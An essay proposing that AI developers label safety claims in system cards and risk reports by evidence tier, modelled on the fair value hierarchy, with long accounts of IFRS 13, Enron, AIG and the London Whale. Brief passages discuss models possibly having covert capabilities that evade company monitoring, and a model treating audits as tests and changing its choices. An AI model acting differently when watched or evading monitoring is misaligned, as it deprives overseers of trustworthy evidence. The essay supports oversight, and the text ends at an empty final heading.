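# Grading the evidence behind claims in AI system cards: lessons from fair value accounting

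## System cards, risk reports and the accounting idea

A system card is a document that an AI company publishes alongside a new model, describing the tests it ran, the safeguards it added and its conclusions about how dangerous the model is. Some of those conclusions follow closely from a test. Others depend on a trend the company fitted to earlier results, or on what its staff think after working with the model, and readers have to work out from the prose which kind of support each conclusion has. Accountants have dealt with a similar problem since the late 2000s. Companies own many assets with no market price, and accounting rules require them to sort the values they report into three classes, according to how much of the calculation an outsider could observe. An AI developer could sort its safety claims in a similar way.

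In September 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research, roughly the point where a model could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The conclusion appears in *System Card* (2026), which covers Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards.

Part of the support is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a 95% interval of 158.20 to 169.00 that Anthropic got by refitting the index on random subsets of the benchmarks. This is a measured result because it comes from specified tests of a specified model. Anthropic then plots the index over time. The new model sits above the old trend line by about the same margin as other recent models of its class, and the company infers from this that progress has not sped up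 again since an earlier one-off jump. That claim is an extrapolation, because Anthropic derived the speed of progress from the scores by a method it describes, rather than measuring it in a test. The rest of the support comes from Anthropic's employees, who used Mythos 5.1 heavily in their own work before release. In the company's view, the model does not seem close to replacing them, particularly the senior ones. This is a judgment call because neither a measurement nor a stated method settles it.

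Anthropic openly names its staff's experience as the most significant factor, so its argument relies most on the evidence that outsiders are least able to check. It has a decent reason for this, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of the automated research tasks that it used to set. It did not run those tasks for Mythos 5.1.

A single argument can also mix kinds of support. In a test named CoBench, a model gets an old snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The score is a measurement, but Anthropic counts it as evidence that the model hasn't reached the threshold because it thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. That figure is an opinion about a model that does not exist yet.

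### Cards, reports and thresholds

The September card is more than 200 pages long and covers topics from weapons-related biology to the model's apparent welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. OpenAI also publishes system cards, and Google publishes an equivalent called a model card.

Unlike a system card, which comes out with a model, a risk report appears periodically, covers all of the company's models at a given date, and argues how large the catastrophic risk from them is. Anthropic tried the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing to a catastrophe at very low but not fully negligible. The company published two reviews with it, one internal and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

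Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to act without the company's monitoring catching it. Claim 3 is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. Four subclaims support Claim 3, including one based on experience with earlier models and one based on the alignment tests. Each subclaim has its own verbal grade, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This layout matters for any labelling scheme, because it is easier to attach a label to a numbered claim than to a paragraph of continuous prose.

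The grades are words with no numbers attached, and they can change for reasons that the argument does not show. In August Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the September card Anthropic added that it had raised the rating because it was less certain, even though it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower one. Earlier, in a June changelog to the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match the section below it, an error that readers could have found only by comparing the two passages.

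Much of this assessment is meant to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's written safety policy requires certain precautions. Developers set these thresholds in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines them in terms of abilities, not test scores. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A higher one covers models that could stand in for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. The threshold for AI research is met if either the models could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy takes to mean within a factor of five, or the pace of AI progress could accelerate dramatically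 for reasons probably related to automation.

These assessments affect which safeguards Anthropic uses. The company finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the lower weapons threshold, so it treats its strongest models as though they do. It screens their conversations in real time with classifiers, limits who can get an exemption, runs a bug bounty and protects the model weights against theft. It decided that Mythos 5.1 falls below the higher threshold, largely because expert testers saw few original ideas and poor strategic judgment, but it kept the wider restrictions on biology research that it had chosen for Mythos 5. What a biologist can ask the public version of the model therefore depends on how a few people at the company weighed scores against expert impressions. Anthropic also uses this framework of assessments to comply with AI laws in California and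 the European Union.

In early November 2026 there was open disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed the AI research threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the current policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic had just stated, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supported the company's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, went further and concluded from the public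 evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

Days later Anthropic announced the next version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and again decided that the model had not triggered the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews most major system cards, objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's decisions about its risk categories are "a function of vibes" but mostly turn out well.

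The difficulty lies in estimating a rate from scattered indicators, and then in deciding what to do when the estimate is 1.9, the threshold is 2 and the range extends to 3. None of these people disputed a benchmark score. Some of the gap may be due to timing, since METR was assessing October and Anthropic's earlier card dates from the start of September. Still, a reader who saw only the words "does not cross the threshold" would not know that the estimate was so close to it, or that the uncertain part was the extrapolation.

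### Fair value and its three levels

Fair value is the price an asset would sell for in an orderly transaction between market participants on the reporting date. "Orderly" excludes fire sales. Accountants need this price even when nobody is selling, so they sort fair values by the source of the inputs to the calculation.

Level 1 is for quoted prices of identical items. A company that owns 1,000 shares of a listed firm looks up the closing price, say $40, and reports $40,000. Anyone can check the price online.

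Level 2 covers values that rest on other observable inputs. In an interest rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate on a notional sum and the other pays whatever the market rate turns out to be. No exchange quotes a price for the contract, but anyone can look up the interest rates that determine its value. Suppose a company has agreed to pay 3% on $10 million for one more year, and the market rate for that year is now 4%. The company will gain 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, at the end of the year, which is worth about $96,000 today at a discount rate of 4%. Two competent accountants should arrive at nearly the same figure.

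A stake in a private company usually belongs in Level 3, where significant inputs are unobservable. Nobody trades the shares, so the owner has to estimate what the business will earn and how heavily to discount those earnings for time and risk. If the business is expected to earn $5 million a year indefinitely, it is worth $50 million at a discount rate of 10%, and a one-tenth stake is worth $5 million. At 12%, the stake is worth about $4.2 million. The higher rate lowers the value by a sixth, and an honest accountant might have picked either one because the correct rate can't be looked up.

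The Level 3 label means that the company itself supplied an important part of the estimate. Accounting rules require the most disclosure for these values. The label does not measure accuracy, and a Level 3 value can be more accurate than it looks.

Anthropic's argument about Mythos 5.1 appears to fit this fairly well. The index score corresponds to the share price, the trend to the swap, and the staff's experience to the private stake. The first pairing is the weakest because a share price comes from strangers trading with their own money, whereas Anthropic's index comes from benchmarks it ran on its own model.

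### Earlier comparisons with financial reporting

The idea that AI companies should learn from accountants dates back at least to June 2023, when the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argued that AI regulation should start with mandatory disclosure of the measurements and controls that developers already use. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) traces the argument to the stock market crash of 1929. After the crash, an American accountants' institute proposed "generally accepted accounting principles" drawn from existing business practice. Laws of 1933 and 1934 then required companies that sold stock to the public to report their finances regularly in a standard format, but Congress left the details to the accountants. Since 1973 a private non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, has set those details, including the three levels.

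O'Reilly wanted something similar for AI, called "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". The AI Disclosures Project, which he co-directs, took up the work in 2024. In a foreword to the 2025 republication of O'Reilly's essay, the project concedes that it "didn't get very far initially", because a standard language for such a young technology was hard to find. It has since moved towards the logs and monitoring data that companies already keep, and towards disclosure through technical protocols. Any new vocabulary could meet the same difficulty, but labelling the basis of a claim requires less agreement than a common set of metrics. Two developers could run entirely different tests and still agree that one sentence reports a result and another an opinion.

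Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate financial statements do. They want independent auditors with deep access to confidential material to verify developers' safety claims, and they propose a body to oversee those auditors, modelled on the one that supervises company auditors in the United States. They disagree with O'Reilly, who suspects that public disclosure and investor scrutiny would achieve more than any central auditing agency. Brundage and colleagues hold that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret.

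Their paper grades audits on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors rely on what the company tells them about a particular system. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out material deception by the company. An audit could earn a high grade even if half the conclusions in the document it covers were judgment calls, and readers could not tell from the grade which half. O'Reilly's proposal concerns what developers should disclose and in what standard form. Neither proposal sorts individual safety claims into tiers by how observable their basis is, which would be a further step.

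Grading the evidence would clearly have helped readers of the September conclusion, where the figure with two decimal places is the least important part of the case. But even the tier for measured results would need care. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines a figure from the Mythos 5.2 card: in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behaviour audit, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a choice it made. This figure comes from a judge's ratings on a ten-point scale, with six as the cut-off, though it looks like a measurement. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to trust the audit's other numbers, however well they are labelled.

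For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore cannot retrace how METR reached its conclusions. If Anthropic labelled a claim based on such material as an extrapolation when it was really a judgment call, only someone with METR's access could dispute the label.

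## How accounting sorts and discloses valuations

In its argument about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic drew one conclusion from inputs of very different quality. Accountants routinely face the same problem, and they have a fixed rule for labelling the result. The rule comes from a standard on fair value that the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) issued in September 2006. People still call the standard FAS 157, although it is now Topic 820 of the board's codified rules, or ASC 820. The international version, the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement* (IFRS 13), followed in 2011. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose rules apply in many countries outside the United States, started from the American text, and the two boards spent 2010 and early 2011 aligning their wording.

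During the financial crisis, markets for many securities became inactive. Owners had to mark to model, which means valuing an asset by calculation because it has no usable market price. The IFRS Foundation's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement* (2022), which records the IASB's reasons, mentions an urgent need to make such values more transparent. The IASB added the three levels to an earlier standard in March 2009 and later moved the disclosures to IFRS 13.

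### Observable inputs first

A company can choose its valuation technique, but it must rely as much as possible on relevant observable inputs and as little as possible on unobservable ones. If an identical asset has a quoted price in an active market, the company must use that price and may not adjust it except in a few narrow cases.

An investor still multiplies the share price by the number of shares held, even if the stake is so large that selling it would push the price down. Some commenters on the draft objected that nobody sells a big stake one share at a time. The boards replied that the size of a holding and the decision to sell it in one block concern the owner and are not features of the share. A Level 1 value can therefore be higher than the amount the owner would receive from a sale.

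When there isn't enough market data, the company has to estimate the price that other people would pay, so it must use the assumptions that buyers and sellers would make, including an allowance for risk. It can start from its own data, but it has to change them if reasonably available information shows that others would use different numbers. It doesn't have to search exhaustively for that information. The company's own plans don't affect the estimate, so an investor who intends to keep a bond until it pays out can't ignore a fall in the bond's price.

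"Observable" means something narrower here than "factual". The value of a share option depends on volatility, or how much the share price swings. Anyone can calculate past volatility from public prices, yet IFRS 13 gives it as an example of a Level 3 input because it typically doesn't match the volatility traders now expect. A company valuing a three-year option might instead extrapolate from the volatility implied by the prices of one-year and two-year options. That estimate can count as Level 2, and so as observable, if prices for three-year options on comparable companies corroborate it.

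### The lowest-input rule

Most valuations combine several inputs. Under paragraph 73 of IFRS 13, the whole valuation takes the level of "the lowest level input that is significant to the entire measurement". A calculation with five observable inputs and one significant unobservable input is Level 3.

A valuation's level depends on its inputs, not on the technique, so the same discounting formula can produce a Level 2 or Level 3 value. Buying a price from an outside supplier does not improve its level. The committee that interprets the international standards confirmed in January 2015 that the level depends on the inputs the supplier used.

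A lot depends on the word "significant", which IFRS 13 does not define as a percentage. The standard requires judgment that takes into account the particular asset, and it gives some examples. If a company holds a ten-year interest rate swap and can observe rates for nine of the years, the swap stays in Level 2 as long as any reasonable estimate for the tenth year would make no significant difference to its value. A company might also value shares it temporarily can't sell by taking a Level 2 price and deducting an amount for the restriction. If the deduction is a significant estimate that doesn't come from market data, the shares drop to Level 3.

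The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which reviews company accounts in the United Kingdom, takes the view in *IFRS 13 'Fair value measurement'* that a company should consider the combined effect of all its unobservable inputs when it decides whether they are significant. That seems right, since otherwise a company could keep a value in Level 2 by splitting one large guess into several small ones. The FRC also counts any adjustment to a model's output as an input. It expects companies to apply a consistent policy on significance but only encourages them to publish it, so readers may not know how a company decided which inputs were significant.

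The IASB admitted that the distinction between Levels 2 and 3 is "inevitably subjective". Some respondents had told the board that calling a Level 3 figure a fair value was misleading, and asked for a different name. The board refused because a different name would have suggested that companies were estimating something else at Level 3. It did not want such a subjective boundary to separate two objectives, so it decided to require more disclosure for Level 3 instead.

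### A bond at Level 2 and Level 3

The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement Illustrative Examples* include a company that borrowed $2 million by issuing a five-year bond at 10% a year. (The examples use an imaginary currency, shown here as dollars.) The bond has four years left, so its holder will receive $200,000 at the end of each of the next three years and $2.2 million at the end of the fourth.

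To value the bond, the investor discounts these payments at the return that buyers would currently demand. This consists of the return on a safe government bond plus a credit spread, the extra return that compensates for the risk that the borrower won't pay. In the example the total is 10.5%. Suppose that 3% of this is the safe return and 7.5% is the spread. The value is then:

200,000/1.105 + 200,000/1.105² + 200,000/1.105³ + 2,200,000/1.105⁴ = $1,968,641

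The value is Level 2 if similar bonds trade regularly and the investor takes the 7.5% from their prices. If nothing similar trades and the investor has to estimate the spread, the value is Level 3, even if the investor also arrives at 7.5% and therefore the same value. The spread is clearly significant, because without it the bond would be worth about $2.52 million.

A case in between is harder to classify. Suppose the market spread is 7% for borrowers with the same credit rating, and the investor adds half a percentage point because this borrower has got into difficulty. At 7% the bond would be worth $2 million, so the addition lowers its value by $31,359, or about 1.6%. If the half point is an estimate, the valuation's level depends on whether 1.6% is significant, and two careful accountants could disagree about that.

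Another example shows how a company might estimate a rate for a mortgage-backed security it holds, which pays out from the repayments on a pool of home loans and has hardly traded for nine months. The company starts with a safe return of 3%. It adds 2.5 points for the spread when the security was issued and 7 points for the rise in spreads since then, based on the most comparable index. It then subtracts half a point for differences between the index and the security, which gives 12%. That half point is the net of two much larger estimates, a deduction of 3.5 points and an addition of 3 points because the security is hard to sell.

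Two brokers, meanwhile, give quotes that imply rates of 15% to 17%. The quotes are not binding or based on actual trades, and the company can't examine how the brokers calculated them. It gives more weight to its own estimate and settles on 13%. Applying the same rates to the four-year bond gives these values:

| Source of the discount rate | Rate | Value of the bond | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed spread | 10.5% | $1,968,641 | 2 |
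| Owner's own estimate | 12% | $1,878,506 | 3 |
| Owner's final choice | 13% | $1,821,532 | 3 |
| Lower end of brokers' range | 15% | $1,714,502 | 3 |
| Upper end of brokers' range | 17% | $1,615,947 | 3 |

The Level 3 values differ by up to $262,559, or about 14% of the value at 13%. The investor could give a reason for any of them, and the label would still be Level 3.

The level also doesn't measure how risky the bond is. The illustrative examples include a second bond with the same face value, interest rate, credit rating and remaining term. It trades on an exchange at 92.9% of its face value, so it is worth $1,858,000 and belongs in Level 1. At that price, buyers are demanding a return of about 12.4% a year, compared with 10.5% for the unlisted bond. The Level 1 bond therefore looks riskier, even though there is better evidence for its price.

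### What Level 3 adds

Some firms have abused the freedom that Level 3 gives them, but even an honest estimate is hard for a reader to use without knowing what went into it. Paragraphs 91 to 99 of IFRS 13 require companies to disclose the level of every fair value and, for Levels 2 and 3, to describe the technique and the inputs. Level 3 values require several further disclosures.

The illustrative tables describe an imaginary company with assets of 1,424 million at fair value, of which 577 million are in Level 1, 341 million in Level 2 and 506 million in Level 3. Its residential mortgage-backed securities are worth 149 million, with 24 million in Level 2 and 125 million in Level 3, so the same kind of asset can appear in both levels.

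For the 125 million, the company has to disclose figures for its significant unobservable inputs. It assumes that between 5% and 50% of the loans will default, with a weighted average of 10%. When a loan defaults, it expects to lose between 40% and 100% of the money, with an average of 60%. The boards wanted readers to be able to compare these assumptions with their own and notice when management changed its mind, not to rebuild the company's model. A range of 5% to 50% is too wide to help much with that, so the average is more useful. In the FRC's experience, this requirement causes the most trouble, because companies name a significant input but leave out the number.

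The company must also publish a reconciliation, a table that explains how the total moved from its opening to its closing value. In condensed form, the example looks like this:

| Millions | Residential mortgage-backed securities | All Level 3 assets |
|---|---|---|
| Opening value | 105 | 495 |
| Transfers into Level 3 | +60 | +60 |
| Transfers out of Level 3 | −5 | −5 |
| Gains and losses | −23 | −10 |
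| Purchases | 0 | +55 |
| Sales and settlements | −12 | −89 |
| Closing value | 125 | 506 |

The Level 3 total for mortgage securities rose even though the company bought none, sold some and lost 23 million on them. It rose because trading in other securities the company already owned had declined, and the company had to move 60 million of them from Level 2 to Level 3. The opening and closing values alone would not show this. The standard requires companies to give a reason for each such transfer and to report transfers in and out separately.

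Companies also have to separate out the unrealized gains and losses on Level 3 assets they still hold. Some companies complained that the reconciliation would be a heavy burden. Investors and analysts told the IFRS Foundation's board that the reconciliation helped them isolate the subjective part of a company's reported earnings, and the board sided with them.

Another disclosure covers the valuation process. A company might explain which group sets its valuation policies, who that group reports to, and how often the company tests its models against actual outcomes. This gives readers some idea of whether anyone in the company could have challenged a valuation.

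The last requirement is a sensitivity disclosure, which describes how a value would change under other assumptions. IFRS 13 requires a description in words for all Level 3 values that companies report regularly. In the model text for the mortgage securities, this description is that a significant rise in defaults would significantly lower their value, which anyone who understands mortgages already knows. For financial assets and liabilities, the company must also calculate the effect of reasonably possible alternative assumptions, if that effect would be significant.

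The calculated version is much more informative. The FRC reproduces one from Greencoat Renewables, a wind farm owner whose investments were worth about €2.11 billion at the end of 2022. Raising the discount rate by half a percentage point would have reduced that value by about €70 million. Power prices 10% below the forecast would have reduced it by €136 million, and closing the wind farms five years earlier would have reduced it by €148 million. Investors who expect lower power prices can use these figures to estimate roughly how much less the investments would be worth. However, Greencoat varied one input at a time and did not show the effect of several being wrong at once.

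### The dropped uncertainty analysis

In May 2009 the IASB proposed requiring companies to disclose a numerical sensitivity analysis for all Level 3 values. In June 2010 the IASB and FASB proposed a more demanding version, the "measurement uncertainty analysis". A company would have had to account for the relationships between its unobservable inputs and show the range of fair values it could reasonably have reported on the measurement date.

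These connections can matter a great deal. Under the average assumptions for the mortgage securities, 10% of loans default and each default loses 60% of the money, so the expected loss is 6%. Doubling the default rate to 20% alone raises the expected loss by six points, to 12%, and raising the loss per default to 80% alone raises it by two points, to 8%. Making both changes raises it to 16%, an increase of ten points rather than eight. This calculation ignores early repayments and the timing of losses, but the combination is realistic because both numbers tend to rise when house prices fall. According to the standard's own model text, they usually move in the same direction.

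The IASB received 92 comment letters on the proposal. Companies that would have had to prepare the analysis doubted that it was workable, and argued that the cost would exceed the benefit once they had combined many different assets into a single class. Respondents to a similar FASB proposal in 2009 had questioned whether the information would be useful, and very few supported it. Investors and other users of accounts, who had asked for more information on uncertainty, were in favour.

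After companies objected, the boards did not require the fuller numerical analysis, which would have reflected connections between assumptions. They required the description in words, including how the inputs affect one another, and the table of quantified inputs, which respondents had suggested as a cheaper alternative. The IASB also kept its existing requirement for a numerical analysis for financial instruments, which does not have to reflect connections between assumptions. The boards promised to keep studying whether the fuller analysis was practical.

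The objection about combined classes has some force, because a range for 125 million of assorted mortgage securities depends on how far their errors would offset one another, which the company would also have to estimate. But the compromise left out the figure a reader would probably want most, a plausible range for the total value.

### American and international rules since 2018

Even in 2011 the two sets of rules differed slightly. The United States never adopted the numerical sensitivity analysis for financial instruments, and it required less of companies whose securities don't trade publicly, partly because investors in those companies have other ways to get information. The gap widened when FASB (2018) amended its disclosure rules in an update, ASU 2018-13. In *FASB's Fair Value Disclosure Requirements* (2026), the accounting firm EisnerAmper was still explaining that update to clients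 in July 2026 as the basis of the American requirements.

American companies no longer have to disclose transfers between Levels 1 and 2, their policy on when a transfer takes effect, or their valuation process for Level 3. According to KPMG's *FASB amends fair value measurement disclosure requirements* (2018), most users did not find the information about transfers useful, and FASB thought the other two disclosures were not worth their cost. In 2011, both boards had considered the information about transfers useful because they believed readers could use it to follow changes in trading activity.

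FASB also now requires public companies to disclose the range and weighted average of their significant unobservable inputs, though they may replace the average with another figure, such as the median, if it reflects the distribution better. Users had told the board that they start their own analysis from these numbers and use them to judge whether management's assumptions are reasonable. IFRS 13 also requires quantitative information, and its illustrative table includes averages, but its text does not explicitly require them.

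The update also changed the wording on sensitivity, because people had confused two questions: how much the value might change in future if conditions change, and how different it could reasonably have been on the reporting date, given what the company didn't know. FASB clarified that it wanted companies to answer the second, though still only in words.

The FASB rejected some further ideas, according to Deloitte's *FASB Issues Standard to Amend Required Fair Value Measurement Disclosures* (2018), including a reconciliation for Levels 1 and 2 like the one for Level 3. Companies told the board that this would be laborious because their systems did not track which level an asset belonged to.

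An IASB member asked about FASB's removal of the valuation process disclosure when the two boards met in 2018. FASB's staff replied that such information was not appropriate for the notes to the accounts, according to IAS Plus' *Fair value PIR and FASB fair value disclosure project [joint with FASB]*. IFRS 13 still requires the disclosure. An American bank with the same mortgage securities would have to publish its assumed default rates, but not who chose them or how often anyone checked the model against what borrowers did.

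## How model-based valuations went wrong

Enron, the American energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001, began marking contracts to model 15 years before the three levels existed. Until then, a company that signed a long contract to supply gas spread the profit over the life of the contract. In 1991 Enron's gas trading subsidiary asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, not to object if it instead recorded the present value of all the expected profit on the day it signed a contract.

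SEC staff suggested that Enron first publish the new figures alongside the traditional ones, until it was clearer how reliable the new figures were. Enron resisted and assured the staff that the values would not depend much on subjective judgment. In January 1992 the staff agreed to the new method on condition that Enron use objective data, but the SEC had no procedure for checking whether it did.

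Enron could look up prices on an exchange for short, standard contracts, but for longer ones it had to forecast gas prices, interest rates and the pace of energy deregulation. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million a year from a contract for ten years. Under the traditional method it reports $10 million each year. If it marks the contract to model at a discount rate of 8%, it reports about $67 million immediately. If the annual profit turns out to be half the forecast, the company has to reverse about $34 million of this, perhaps years after it paid bonuses on the deal. Staff in Enron's retail energy business received bonuses based on the full estimated value. Enron also had to keep signing new contracts to report the same profit as the year before.

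By 2000, unrealized trading gains made up more than half of Enron's $1.41 billion pretax profit. Its annual report said only that the values reflected management's "best estimate" after considering various factors.

### Enron's video venture

In April 2000 Enron's broadband subsidiary agreed to stream films to homes for Blockbuster, the largest American video retailer. According to the SEC's 2003 *Complaint* against two of the subsidiary's executives, Enron did not yet have the technology for this, and Blockbuster did not have the rights to show new films online. By late summer the subsidiary expected to miss its earnings target for the year. It estimated its revenue over the life of the contract, transferred the contract to a joint venture, and sold part of its interest to an investment vehicle created by a Canadian bank.

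Enron received $111 million and reported all of it as earnings, $53 million in the last quarter of 2000 and $58 million in the first quarter of 2001. The two companies ended the contract on 9 March 2001, about three weeks before the second of those quarters ended.

A real sale would have given some evidence of the contract's value, because the buyer would have risked its own money. The SEC alleged that Enron had secretly promised its joint venture partner and the bank that they would not lose money. If so, the price reflected only Enron's own forecast.

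In the US, a FASB task force responded in November 2002 by banning mark-to-market accounting for energy contracts because it was concerned that companies could easily inflate the values, as Eng, Saudagaran and Yoon (2009) explain in *A note on value relevance of mark-to-market values of energy contracts*. Companies still had to carry derivatives at fair value, but the new guidance barred them from reporting a gain on the first day of a contract unless a quoted price, a comparable transaction or a technique using observable data supported it.

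According to the finance magazine CFO, corporate lawyers then became reluctant to approve first-day gains on other derivatives, and in 2005 FASB decided to effectively lift this restriction while working on the fair value standard. That standard, issued in 2006, used observability to classify valuations rather than as a condition for reporting the gain at all.

### AIG and the frozen mortgage market

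Companies started to use the three levels in 2007 and 2008, just as trading in mortgage securities largely stopped, and they had to move many of their holdings into Level 3. The insurer AIG had contracts that were particularly hard to value. Its Financial Products subsidiary had sold credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays regular fees and the seller pays the buyer if a borrower defaults. Many of these swaps covered collateralized debt obligations, securities that pay out from a pool of other debts, such as mortgage bonds. AIG had insured only the "super senior" part of each obligation, which loses money only after losses have used up all the parts below it.

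There was no market for the swaps, so AIG valued them using the prices of about 20,000 underlying debts. On 5 December 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the subsidiary, told investors that many of these debts had rarely or never traded even in good times, and that management used a good deal of judgment to fill the gaps. He said that part of a mortgage bond index that people considered the most liquid guide available had opened 22% higher the previous Friday, lost most of the gain within hours and closed up 1%. These moves came from a few trades worth no more than $100 million in total.

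Cassano's estimate of the loss for November brought the total for the year to about $1.6 billion. Two months later, AIG's *Form 8-K* (2008), a type of filing for important news, revealed how the company had calculated it:

| Cumulative loss in 2007, in millions | 30 September | 31 October | 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustments | $352 | $899 | $5,964 |
| Adjustment for protective features | 0 | 0 | −$732 |
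| "Negative basis" adjustment | – | – | −$3,628 |
| Loss disclosed to investors | $352 | $899 | $1,604 |

The first adjustment was for terms in the securities that protected the super senior part, for example by diverting cash to it when the pool did badly. AIG made the second because it reasoned that its swaps had lost less value than the securities. Buyers of the securities were demanding more compensation for credit risk than sellers of swaps on the same securities, partly because buyers have to put up cash. Together the two adjustments removed 73% of the loss.

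AIG had also changed its inputs every month. In September it used generic credit spreads from an outside supplier, in October it adjusted them for movements in the mortgage index, and in November it switched to prices from the managers of the underlying pools. With the October inputs, the November loss would have been $1,687 million after the adjustment for protective features. The new method therefore produced nearly the same loss as the old one, which may have made the larger adjustment look reasonable, but this was weak support because the match depended on a $3.6 billion correction.

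In the same filing, AIG admitted that it could not reliably quantify the negative basis adjustment and would leave it out of its annual accounts. Its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), had concluded that AIG's controls over the valuation had a material weakness, meaning a flaw serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts. The share price fell by about 12%. On 28 February AIG reported that the loss had reached $11.1 billion, according to the *AIG Statement Summary* (2010), which draws on interviews by the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Dropping the adjustment explains about $3.6 billion of the increase, and the rest came from end-of-December market data.

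Accounts differ on who knew about the adjustment before the investor meeting. A PwC working paper from the audit recorded that AIG's senior management had apparently not heard of it until early February. Cassano insisted that both senior management and PwC had heard about it before the meeting. PwC's notes of a meeting on 29 November support Cassano, since they mention a possible adjustment of up to 10% for the difference between the two markets. At the investor meeting, another AIG executive explained that the market valued swaps and securities differently, but nobody gave the amount, so investors could not tell from the description of the method that most of the loss depended on the adjustment.

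### Whether fair value made the crisis worse

AIG said in a filing that the valuation losses did not indicate the losses it might realize over time. Many bankers and politicians made a similar complaint about fair value in general. They argued that in a frozen market the only prices come from desperate sellers, and that companies forced to use those prices become desperate sellers too.

Suppose a bank has $100 of securities, $92 of debt and $8 of capital, and must keep its capital at 8% of its assets. If the price of the securities falls by 4%, the bank has $96 of securities and $4 of capital. Unless it can raise more capital, it must sell $46 of securities into an already falling market to shrink to $50 of assets. Other banks then have to write down the same securities and sell some of their own.

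*Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* (2010), by the accounting researchers Christian Laux and Christian Leuz, found little support for this argument. Banks carried most of their loans at historical cost. For many of the securities that banks did carry at fair value, regulators excluded unrealized losses from their measure of capital. The rules also let companies use models instead of prices from forced sales. Laux and Leuz accepted that some markets may have had downward spirals, but they saw little evidence that fair value accounting had caused them. They also found little sign of excessive write-downs, and the evidence at the time suggested that banks were valuing their assets too highly.

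AIG's case fits this view better than the critics' view. Its first published loss for November was far below the figure it calculated from its own data. It ran short of cash largely because its contracts required it to hand over collateral as the insured securities lost value, whatever accounting method it used. The critics were right that prices in a market like the one Cassano described are poor evidence of what a security will eventually pay. But investors who want to know whether a company can survive the next few months also need to know what the security would sell for today.

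### JPMorgan's choice of prices

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, in trades that became known as the London Whale. Its traders lowered their reported losses without relying on an unobservable input. Dealers quote a price at which they will buy a derivative and a slightly higher price at which they will sell it, and JPMorgan had usually valued its holdings at the midpoint. In January 2012, according to the think tank Demos, the traders started using prices near one end of this range, always the end that made their losses look smaller.

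A small difference in price matters a lot on a very large position. Suppose a bank owns contracts with a face value of $100 billion, and dealers quote 99.00 to 99.20 per 100 of face value. Valuing the contracts at 99.20 instead of the midpoint, 99.10, adds $100 million to their reported value. A company may depart from the midpoint if another price in the quoted range represents fair value better, so an outsider looking at one contract on one day would probably see nothing wrong. The pattern only becomes clear when someone compares many contracts, or compares the traders' prices with the midpoints they had used before.

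Dealers' quotes are observable, so a value based on them would normally belong in Level 2, which requires less disclosure than Level 3. That label would have been correct, but it would have given readers less reason to worry about these values than about an honest estimate in Level 3.

JPMorgan also replaced the model it used to measure the portfolio's value at risk, an estimate of the loss that the portfolio should exceed only on unusually bad days. A management task force at the bank blamed errors in the new model for masking the losses, according to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*. Those errors can only be part of the explanation, because a faulty risk model can hide how much a bank stands to lose, but the bank's valuations should still show the losses it has already made. A bipartisan Senate report accused the bank of trying to hide the losses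 from regulators and the public, and criticized the bank's federal regulator for failing to discover the trades, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013).

### The risk Deutsche Bank left out

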